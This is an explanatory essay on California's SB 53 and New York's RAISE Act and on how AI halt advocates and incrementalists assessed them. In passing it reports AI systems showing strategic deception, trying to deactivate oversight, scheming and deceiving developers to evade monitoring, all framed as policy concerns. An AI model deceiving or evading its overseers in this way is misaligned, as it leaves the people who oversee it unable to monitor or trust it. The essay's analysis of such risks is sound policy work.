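# How AI Halt Advocates and Incrementalists Read the 2025 Frontier AI Transparency Laws

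## What do the laws require, and who disagrees about them?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act are the first US laws aimed at catastrophic risk from the most advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December. Both apply to "frontier" models, general-purpose systems whose training takes an amount of computing power that only a few companies can afford. The laws rely mainly on disclosure. A company must publish how it manages the risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, keep to what it has published, and report certain incidents to the state.

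People who fear the same catastrophes disagree about how much these laws are worth. Halt advocates want frontier development stopped, usually by international agreement, until someone can show that it is safe. Incrementalists want rules and institutions built in steps, starting with disclosure. Much of their argument depends on what the two statutes contain and what lawmakers removed before passing them.

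### From the veto of SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 was a second attempt at AI safety legislation, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. That bill, carried by State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, would have required developers of large models, and the companies supplying their computing power, to put safeguards in place against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models. Developers would have needed the ability to switch off models under their control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

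Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected chiefly to how the bill determined what to regulate. He argued that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller specialised ones might prove as dangerous, and so could give the public "a false sense of security". It also imposed strict standards on a large system's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the system in a risky setting. But he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a state-only approach might be warranted if Congress did nothing.

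Newsom then asked a group of academics led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley and the former state supreme court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to study the question. Their final report, published in June 2025, favoured transparency based on the principle of "trust but verify", which the group's leaders repeated in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Wiener wrote the report's recommendations into SB 53.

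The new bill was much narrower than the old one, and it was narrowed further before it passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, calls it "very light-touch" and lists what Wiener had given up to meet objections. He had dropped independent audits, which were due to begin in 2030, and whistleblower protection for contractors. He had also raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million, cut the top fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which companies the law covers. The Senate gave its final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed the bill a year to the day after his veto. Oddly, given his reasons for that veto, the law still applies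 to developers based on computing power and company size.

### What SB 53 requires

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or started to. The heavier duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

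Nearly everything in the law depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must occur in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user. The statute has no higher tier for human extinction, so a risk of extinction triggers the same duties as a risk of a billion-dollar cyberattack.

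The law's central duty is that a large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside evaluators, the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The law leaves the content of these policies to the company and prescribes no particular standards, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted. However, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. One awkward result is that a vague framework is easier to obey than a precise one. The developer may also rewrite the framework, but it must publish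 any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller companies need only list a few facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of third-party involvement. The "system cards" that leading companies already issue with new models meet the requirement if they contain this information. Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original information for five years.

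Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count, and three of them require that harm has already happened: death or injury resulting from tampering with or theft of model weights, death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially greater catastrophic risk. The theft of a model's weights would therefore not by itself require a report if nobody was hurt. The reports are exempt from public records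 requests, but from January 2027 the agency must issue an anonymised summary each year.

Large developers must also send the same agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, which may be more capable than any they have released. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. The summaries are confidential.

The whistleblower section protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not stop these employees from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee shows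 in court that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. Employees with other jobs can rely only on California's general whistleblower law.

Finally, no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and large developers may not misstate their compliance with their frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. One commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, thought this would backfire because companies would say less about catastrophic risk. The summary's author, who posts as tlevin, replied that the other duties require companies to publish something about it. The commenter still thought companies would say less in interviews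 and blog posts, where no such duty applies, and the objection seems sound there.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. Accounts based on earlier drafts may still give the old figure of $10 million. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and only against large frontier developers, so a smaller company that skips its transparency report breaks the law without facing this fine.

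### The RAISE Act in its successive versions

New York's law is harder to describe because Hochul signed one text after agreeing to replace it with another. State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the bill on 27 March 2025. The first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a yearly independent audit, protected employees and contractors who raised concerns, and set fines of up to 5 per cent of what a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, rising to 15 per cent for repeat violations.

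*Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) reports that both houses passed a revised bill on 12 June 2025. The bill no longer included the audit or the employee protections. The passed text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), still differed in kind from SB 53. It covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models, and it required them to publish a "safety and security protocol", implement appropriate safeguards, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Developers had 72 hours to report incidents, including near misses. The theft or escape of model weights counted, as did a critical failure of safety controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. Fines were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later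 ones, and the Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction.

The most important provision of the June text forbade large developers to deploy any frontier model whose release or use would pose an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused in specified ways. The bill did not define "unreasonable", so the courts would have had to. This was the only clause in either state's law that would have made releasing a dangerous model illegal in itself, even if the developer's disclosures were candid.

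In December Hochul signed that same text, though she complained in her memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed because the legislature had agreed to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the retreat to pressure from the technology industry and notes that the sponsors wanted stronger guardrails.

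The replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the earlier signed text and substitutes an act that follows SB 53 almost word for word. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it moved the start date to 1 January 2027. The earlier text was to take effect 90 days after signing, on 19 March, so on the dates alone the bar on unsafe deployment was in effect for about a week.

| | SB 53, final text | RAISE Act, passed June and signed December 2025 | RAISE Act, amended March 2026 |
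|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | As SB 53 |
| Bar on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or a schedule the developer sets | No | Every three months, or a schedule the regulator agrees to |
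| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Injunctions for breaking the safety duties | No | Yes | No |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 |

Published summaries differ on what the 2026 amendments removed. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an otherwise detailed law firm comparison, lists an annual audit and a whistleblower section among the provisions removed. Both were in the March 2025 draft but not in the bill that the legislature passed. The amendments actually removed the deployment bar, injunctions, the duty to implement appropriate safeguards, the record-keeping on tests and the reporting of near misses, and they cut the maximum fine by 90 percent.

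The amended act also adopted SB 53's requirements for transparency reports and summaries of risk from internal use. It created an office within the Department of Financial Services, New York's financial regulator, that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. No California agency has these powers under SB 53. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a statement of its ownership and contacts and paid a share of the office's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

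### What neither law does

Neither law sets a level of safety that a model must reach. Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, points out that neither explicitly requires any specific test, which leaves open how much testing a company must do to comply. A developer could probably satisfy both laws by describing thin testing and modest safeguards and then doing what it described. The California Legislature acknowledged this limit in its findings, writing that it intended to create more transparency but that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

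The laws do not require a developer to have a licence. New York's filing rule is the closest to a licensing requirement, since a developer cannot lawfully operate without a current statement, but the statement covers who owns the company and whom to contact. The act gives the regulator no power to reject a company because its model is dangerous.

Neither state can use its law to stop a training run. The statutes don't require approval before training begins, and the remedy for breaking their safety duties is a fine afterward. If a company promised in its own framework to suspend training at some danger threshold and then carried on, California could fine it up to $1 million. Even New York's June text would not have let the state stop a training run, because its bar applied to deployment and its definition of "deploy" expressly excluded training and developing a model.

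### The two camps

The best-known halt advocates are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the same month that Newsom signed SB 53. The "it" in the title is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree internationally to stop work towards it. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, released a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. The campaign groups PauseAI and ControlAI are also halt advocates. These groups do not all want to stop the same thing. A ban on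 superintelligence alone would leave many current systems untouched, while a halt to frontier training would keep the industry near its current level.

The incrementalists include the people who wrote and promoted the laws: Wiener in California, Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores in New York, and SB 53's three sponsoring groups, Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported SB 53 before it passed. Incrementalists also disagree among themselves. Some think disclosure is about right for a technology that governments do not yet understand. Others wanted much more and accepted what could pass, as the discarded audits in both states suggest. Gounardes's signing announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), says the act "sets a new floor for AI safety". Future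 of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom offered his state's law as a blueprint for others.

The camps overlap because their positions address different questions. Someone who believes that only a treaty would prevent disaster can still want states to receive incident reports. The Future of Life Institute, for example, praised SB 53 and also called for a ban on developing superintelligence. An incrementalist may accept that development should stop if the evidence of danger becomes strong enough, and value disclosure as the way to get that evidence.

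Many of those who fought over the laws were neither halt advocates nor incrementalists. The industry associations Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 outright, and TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless amended, although the committee that recorded these positions warned that the last changes might have come too late for some groups to respond. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws about a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, and by March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override such laws with federal law. Developers are not reliably incrementalists either, as the split over SB 1047 had shown. Musk, who cautiously supported that bill, had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause and was by then running his own frontier AI company.

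## What did each camp expect before the laws passed?

Both camps had put their views in writing before Newsom signed SB 53, but few of these texts make predictions. Most describe a strategy or argue for a proposal, so we often have to infer what the writers would have predicted about a disclosure law.

### MIRI turns from research to advocacy

For most of its history MIRI worked on alignment, the technical problem of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in the *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI would put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its policy goal was an agreement among major governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

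MIRI turned to policy because it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and had gained some hope in governments. Its staff had previously expected more from a technical solution because a treaty seemed so hard to achieve. But after the release of ChatGPT, the public and policymakers took arguments about extinction more seriously than the staff had expected. Bourgon recalled that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began a US Senate forum by asking participants how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. Bourgon still wrote that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan looked worse.

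MIRI also said in the update that if governments would not agree to a halt, they should at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decided to. Bourgon added that this might be a critical time to set precedents, which governments could build on after a major AI disaster that humanity survived. The update does not say whether a state disclosure law would count as such a precedent.

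In a footnote, MIRI's Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the new priorities. She argued for more technical research, including work on safety standards, and expected more from influencing AI companies than from hoping for substantial regulation in the next one to three years. SB 53 passed within that period, but the two camps dispute whether it is substantial.

In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI wrote that it wanted major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide and that nothing less would prevent humanity's destruction. It also came close to predicting how laws like SB 53 would turn out, saying it feared that most legislation meant to keep humanity alive would "be ground down into ineffective compromises". MIRI reasoned that politicians build coalitions by trading concessions, and that they would pass strong enough laws only once they understood that misaligned, smarter-than-human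 AI would kill everyone, including their own children. It therefore refused to soften its message to gain influence. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments acted internationally to suspend frontier research.

### Why light regulation looked inadequate

In May 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team gave a fuller argument in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), which described four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher wrote for their team, not for MIRI as a whole.

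In their preferred scenario, Off Switch and Halt, countries build the means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI and eventually use them to impose a global moratorium, possibly for decades. In a US National Project, the American government races to build the most advanced systems and control everyone else's. Under a Threat of Sabotage, rival powers hold one another back by threatening to disrupt competing AI projects with cyberattacks or even destroy data centres. The Light-Touch scenario is roughly the world of 2025, in which private companies develop AI and governments interfere little. Barnett and Scher rated the dangers of each scenario as follows, where "lock-in" means a lasting authoritarian regime or another harmful order that nobody can undo.

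| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

In the Light-Touch scenario, by definition, company boards and chief executives direct the development of AI, not officials. Barnett and Scher allowed that a government in this scenario might require security measures or regulate companies to discourage racing. The United States would therefore remain in the scenario after passing a disclosure law such as SB 53, which leaves boards and executives in charge.

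Halt advocates' objections to Light-Touch did not depend on how well a legislature drafted its rules. They expected companies to develop very powerful models before being able to protect them from theft by foreign states. Rivals would steal the models and competition would intensify, leaving developers less time to notice and solve problems. Companies might also release capable models openly, which would give terrorists access to help with biological weapons.

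Barnett and Scher then described three ways a lightly governed world might become safe in the long run. One country or company could use a decisive lead to impose control on the rest. Defensive technology could advance fast enough to block every serious attack. Or the United States and China could monitor each other while slowly making their systems more capable. They argued that all three require alignment to be fairly easy and defences to hold against rogue actors, and they doubted both. They also did not think a treaty could forbid only misaligned AI while allowing other progress, since current methods cannot reliably tell the two apart. A state official reading a company's risk assessment would have the same trouble distinguishing them.

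When halt advocates called Light-Touch "untenable", they meant both that it was unsafe and that it would not last. They found it hard to imagine governments staying out of AI development once AI affected military power. That prediction could come true without helping halt advocates, because a government might intervene to race other countries.

The ratings in the table are the authors' own judgements, and they refer readers mostly to earlier work for the claim that alignment is hard. They list that claim among their main disagreements with other people and say their plans would change if it proved badly wrong. Someone who thinks alignment is manageable has much less reason to accept their verdict on light regulation.

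Although the MIRI researchers had given a reason to think modest laws inadequate, they still saw a use for them. Writing four months before Newsom signed SB 53, they asked which light-touch measures would put the world in a better position to build an off switch later, and gave transparency reporting requirements as an example. Their open questions included whether companies would tell the government if they found evidence that their systems were dangerous, and how to stop companies from "sandbagging" safety tests, for example by testing with little effort, giving outside evaluators a weaker version of the model or leaving out important results.

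### How halt advocates treated SB 1047

Halt advocates had a chance to comment on a state bill stronger than SB 53 in 2024, before it was vetoed. MIRI's *September 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the bill neutrally and noted that prediction markets gave it about a 50 per cent chance of becoming law. The *October 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported the veto and pointed readers to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander disputing Newsom's reasons. Neither issue endorsed or opposed the bill. This is consistent with MIRI expecting compromises to be ineffective, but two news items are weak evidence of what its staff thought.

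The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, was openly angry. In *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, its executive director, Anthony Aguirre (2024), called the veto "incredibly disappointing". He said the bill only required the largest companies to do safety testing they had already promised. He thought their lobbying showed that they wanted to "be accountable to no one", and he called for laws at the state, federal and global levels. At least in this statement, he treated state and global laws as compatible.

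Some prominent scientists also regarded SB 1047 as a minimum. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose public warnings MIRI credited with shifting opinion in 2023, joined the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell in calling it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointing out that it created no licensing regime (*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, 2024). SB 53 would fall short by that standard. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, published while SB 53 was on Newsom's desk, called it a "weaker sequel".

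### The case for starting with disclosure

Incrementalists found their fullest justification in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by the working group that Newsom appointed after the veto. The group drew on empirical research, history, and modelling and simulations, and summed up its approach as "trust but verify". It proposed principles, not a bill, under which companies would remain free to innovate but would be asked to show outsiders how they were managing the risks.

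AI companies had published safety frameworks with thresholds that were supposed to trigger protective action, but the California Frontier AI Working Group still found "systemic opacity in key areas", as the law firm Jones Walker noted in its summary. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) lists what the group wanted developers to disclose: risks and risk reduction measures, cybersecurity, pre-release assessments, post-release effects, and how they obtain training data. The group also considered third-party risk assessments essential. It favoured legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models, according to The Verge's *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*.

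This approach uses rules partly to learn what the rules should be. Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint* explains that the group wanted policies that produce new evidence through disclosure, adversarial testing, audits and reports of adverse events. CDO Magazine reports that the group still argued for early action, using tobacco and climate change as historical analogies, and warned that doing nothing could lock in unsafe norms.

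SB 53 adopted only part of this. Wiener gave up the audits, so the final law did more to make companies publish safety claims than to have someone independent check them.

The working group's own evidence also included cases in which AI systems had shown "strategic deception" and tried to deactivate oversight. Jones Walker thought these cases raised profound questions about whether anyone, even with outside evaluators, could verify that such systems were safe, a concern halt advocates would have recognised.

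Wiener and the bill's sponsors made a more practical case. After the 2024 veto, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener promised that California would continue to lead on AI safety and was "not going anywhere". Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor of both bills, was less optimistic. In its *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), director Teri Olle said Newsom had forfeited the country's "most promising opportunity" to put guardrails on AI. In support of SB 53, Wiener's office argued that several developers already had strong safety practices, and that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" to create a level playing field. A company that pays for careful testing is at a disadvantage if its competitors can skip it. Aguirre had made a similar argument about SB 1047.

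Publication might also change companies' behaviour without a regulator. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz hoped that companies would do better work if everyone could examine it, since outsiders could point out failures and apply public pressure. But he was describing a bill with annual audits, safety tests that outsiders could replicate and possible injunctions. SB 53 has none of these, so any similar improvement would depend much more on what companies choose to reveal and who reads it.

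Supporters of legislation also saw a risk in passing it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, backed SB 1047 even in weakened form. But in *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, he worried in 2024 that lawmakers would be tempted to conclude, "Great, AI has been taken care of".

### Anthropic's proposal

The clearest argument from inside the industry was Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, published on 7 July 2025. It proposed rules that a state, the federal government or an international body could adopt. The rules would apply only to the largest developers. Anthropic suggested example thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion in annual research and development or capital spending.

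Each company covered would publish a "secure development framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces unreasonable risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms and the dangers of misaligned autonomous models. It would certify that it was following the framework and publish a system card with each model, summarising the tests, the results and any safeguards the results required. Lying about compliance would be illegal, which Anthropic thought would make existing whistleblower protections apply.

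SB 53 closely resembles this. Its final revenue threshold of $500 million covers fewer companies than Anthropic's example would have, but the law also requires reports of safety incidents and of risks from internal use, neither of which is among Anthropic's main principles.

Anthropic opposed detailed government standards because methods for evaluating models become outdated within months. Agreeing on good standards could take "months to years", so disclosure was meant as an interim measure. It would also give policymakers evidence to help them decide whether they needed to regulate further.

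Anthropic acknowledged that it already had such a policy, as did Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, so the law would require little that leading companies were not already doing. Anthropic argued that companies could stop voluntary disclosures at any time, whereas legally required ones "could not be withdrawn in the future as models become more powerful". It saw the law more as a way to keep the best companies from backsliding than as a way to improve them. Anthropic also stood to benefit, since a law modelled on its own practice would be easy for it to follow and would bind its competitors.

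### The assumptions behind the disagreement

Different timelines do not fully explain the disagreement between the camps. In autumn 2023 MIRI asked most of its researchers how many years away they thought artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people across most intellectual tasks) was. The median answer was 9 years and the mean 14.6, with one outlier at 52. Barnett and Scher expected catastrophically dangerous systems within years to decades, possibly in the 2020s, and thought AI would go from roughly human level to superhuman in under a decade. Anthropic's proposal describes AI as advancing rapidly but gives no date.

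Nine years is long enough for several rounds of legislation. California went from a vetoed bill to a signed one in one year. MIRI sees the timelines as hopeless because it also thinks alignment could take decades of research, so even steadily improving laws would not leave enough time unless one of them stopped development.

The most important disagreement is therefore probably over how hard alignment is. In the discussion below MIRI's strategy update, one commenter argued that because very few people had tried original approaches and scientific breakthroughs can come suddenly, researchers might solve the problem within ten years. Another, replying from MIRI's side, was confident that this would not happen, but admitted that without this premise they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention". Anthropic's proposal treats misalignment as a risk that companies must manage and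 takes no position on how hard it is. But recommending disclosure as an interim measure assumes that companies can safely keep building more powerful systems in the meantime, and the proposal does not defend that assumption.

The camps agreed on some of the facts about testing but drew different conclusions. MIRI wrote in its communications strategy that by the time anyone could demonstrate the most worrying capabilities, it would be too late. In its October 2024 newsletter, it noted that OpenAI had given outside testers access to its o1 model only a week before release, and that one of them, Apollo Research, found the model acting deceptively in some situations. Anthropic agreed that tests were immature, and the California working group had recorded deception by AI systems. Incrementalists saw this as a reason to keep the rules flexible and collect more evidence. Halt advocates thought it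 foolish to continue development based on evidence that might not show the danger. Disclosure could prompt lawmakers to act if tests usually reveal problems early, but it may produce years of reassuring reports if they do not.

The last disagreement was about cooperation between countries. Barnett and Scher assumed that governments could agree on a long halt and enforce it, partly by controlling the specialised chips that AI training requires, though they admitted that the political will did not yet exist. Some people in the industry preferred competition. In an October 2024 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, briefly argued that a coalition of democracies should race to build powerful AI, according to MIRI's newsletter that month. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, replied that this would be a "suicide race", because humanity was closer to building such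 systems than to controlling them. MIRI agreed with Tegmark.

A state transparency law is much smaller in scale than a treaty and does not require China's agreement. Scott Singer, a lead writer of the California report, told The Verge that the state could lead a "harmonization effort" among US states. People who consider a treaty unrealistic may therefore prefer a modest law that can pass. Those who think only a treaty would work may see it as useful preparation or as a distraction.

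### What each view implied

The table shows what these positions implied before SB 53 became law. "Stated" means the view appears in a text from before the signing. "Inferred" means the view follows from the position but does not appear directly in the texts discussed here. The Future of Life Institute has its own column because it campaigned for state legislation in a way that MIRI did not.

| | MIRI | Future of Life Institute | Incrementalists |
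|---|---|---|---|
| Would a law pass? | A modest one might (inferred). A strong enough one would pass only if policymakers understood the danger of extinction (stated). | Possibly, but against fierce lobbying by the industry (inferred). | Yes, if it was narrower than SB 1047 (inferred). |
| How strong would it be? | Most bills would become ineffective compromises (stated). | It should at least enforce companies' existing promises (stated). Lobbying would probably weaken it (inferred). | It should begin with light, flexible requirements, according to Anthropic (stated). The California working group also wanted third-party assessments (stated). |
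| What would follow it? | Transparency rules might help governments build an off switch later (stated). Laws like these would not lead to a halt by themselves (inferred). | State, federal and global laws should all be part of the response (stated as a demand). | Disclosure would show whether more regulation was needed (stated). Other states might adopt similar policies (stated as a hope). |
| How would developers behave? | They would keep racing under light regulation (stated). They might hide or fail to notice dangers (stated as a concern). | Without binding law they would play by their own rules (stated). | They could no longer withdraw their disclosures (stated). Public scrutiny would improve their safety work (inferred). |

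## How did MIRI and other advocates of a halt read the laws?

MIRI had predicted that most AI safety bills would end as ineffective compromises, and SB 53 lost its audits and 90% of its maximum fine before it passed. But MIRI doesn't seem to have cited the law as proof of its prediction. There is no known statement for or against SB 53 or the RAISE Act from MIRI, Yudkowsky, Soares or Bourgon, though they write and speak so often that one may well exist.

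Two other texts are better evidence of how halt advocates value this kind of law. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team blog published a comment on a federal disclosure bill. In June 2026, a writer who wants superintelligence banned went through the usual provisions of weak AI laws one by one. Both welcomed such laws but thought much more had to follow.

### What MIRI talked about instead

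MIRI still says on its website that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until someone has solved alignment. Its public work in 2026 followed from that position. MIRI's mid-year update to supporters listed an op-ed in The Hill urging the US government to lead a global halt, two long interviews with Soares, and an event at Yale where Bourgon had been due to debate whether to ban superintelligence. The update doesn't mention either state law. Bourgon's interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking that May also focused on an international agreement, with questions about chip tracking, limits on training, inspections and a deal between the United States and China.

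Anthropic wrote in June that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop frontier development. In the update, MIRI responded to this partial concession by telling readers that it was an excellent time to ask their political representatives to support an international halt. It did not suggest asking for smaller measures, such as an audit requirement.

MIRI also started a news channel, AI StopWatch, but too late to cover the passage of the laws. According to Mitch Howe's *Against the AI Framing Multiverse*, part of MIRI's communications team launched it in May 2026, about two months after Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act. The channel is for people outside the field, such as members of Congress. It carries two to five posts a day on subjects that include jobs and privacy as well as extinction, so it may have mentioned one of the laws in passing. Later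 that year, the main items on MIRI's blog included a memo on whether anyone could still switch off self-sufficient AI agents and another collecting Chinese statements in favour of global AI governance.

This silence is at most a sign that MIRI thought its time was better spent on other things, not evidence of opposition. MIRI had also reported on SB 1047, a stronger bill, without endorsing or opposing it. Yudkowsky and Soares had a book to promote, published the same month Newsom signed SB 53. Barnett and Scher, of MIRI's governance team, had named transparency reporting as a light measure that might help governments build an off switch later.

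### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The closest thing to a MIRI verdict on disclosure laws is a post about a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) appeared on 7 November, between the signings of the California and New York laws. Its author wrote in a personal capacity, so the post does not commit MIRI. The author called the bill an exciting step, found only a handful of small issues, and wrote that "overall, it looks great to me".

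The bill would require developers to disclose information about an advanced AI system, including its data, weights and architecture, to a new Department of Energy evaluation programme before deploying it. This is much more demanding than California's SB 53, which makes a large developer publish a summary of its own risk assessments. With access to the model itself, the federal programme could reach its own conclusions instead of relying on the company's.

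The author liked the timing, because a government that sees a system before its release has some chance to act on what it finds. The author also liked that the programme would look for loss of control, use as a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", where an AI system pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. The Department of Energy would have to assess whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and recommend how to oversee them, with nationalisation among the options. To the author, this showed that the senators took superintelligence seriously. SB 53 also covers loss of control but has no provision on superintelligence.

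Above all, the bill would give Congress, within 360 days, a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight, which might include standards, certification, licensing or a new agency. In the author's view, the bill creates understanding now so that the government can act later. Anthropic had similarly argued that July that disclosure would provide evidence on whether to regulate further. But the bill sets a deadline for the next proposal, while Anthropic left open whether there would be one.

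The author found two things missing, one of which was an international plan. In the author's view, superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so the recommendation to Congress should also have to explain how the United States could be sure that other countries were preventing or managing its development. The author thought this would probably require international agreements and ways to verify that countries were keeping them.

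The other was coverage of what happens inside companies. The bill requires disclosure before deployment, but not before a company trains a system or uses it internally. The government therefore could not be sure what AI companies had built until they were ready to release it. The author argued that a superintelligence could threaten everyone even before its developer used it internally.

On internal use, California's law goes further than the bill because it requires large developers to send the state summaries of their risk assessments. But these may arrive months after the use began, and the state has few ways to check them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that does not call for a halt, argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without a systematic way to verify compliance, enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower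 tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Neither state law requires a company to disclose a training run before starting it, and neither includes an international plan, which a state could hardly carry out.

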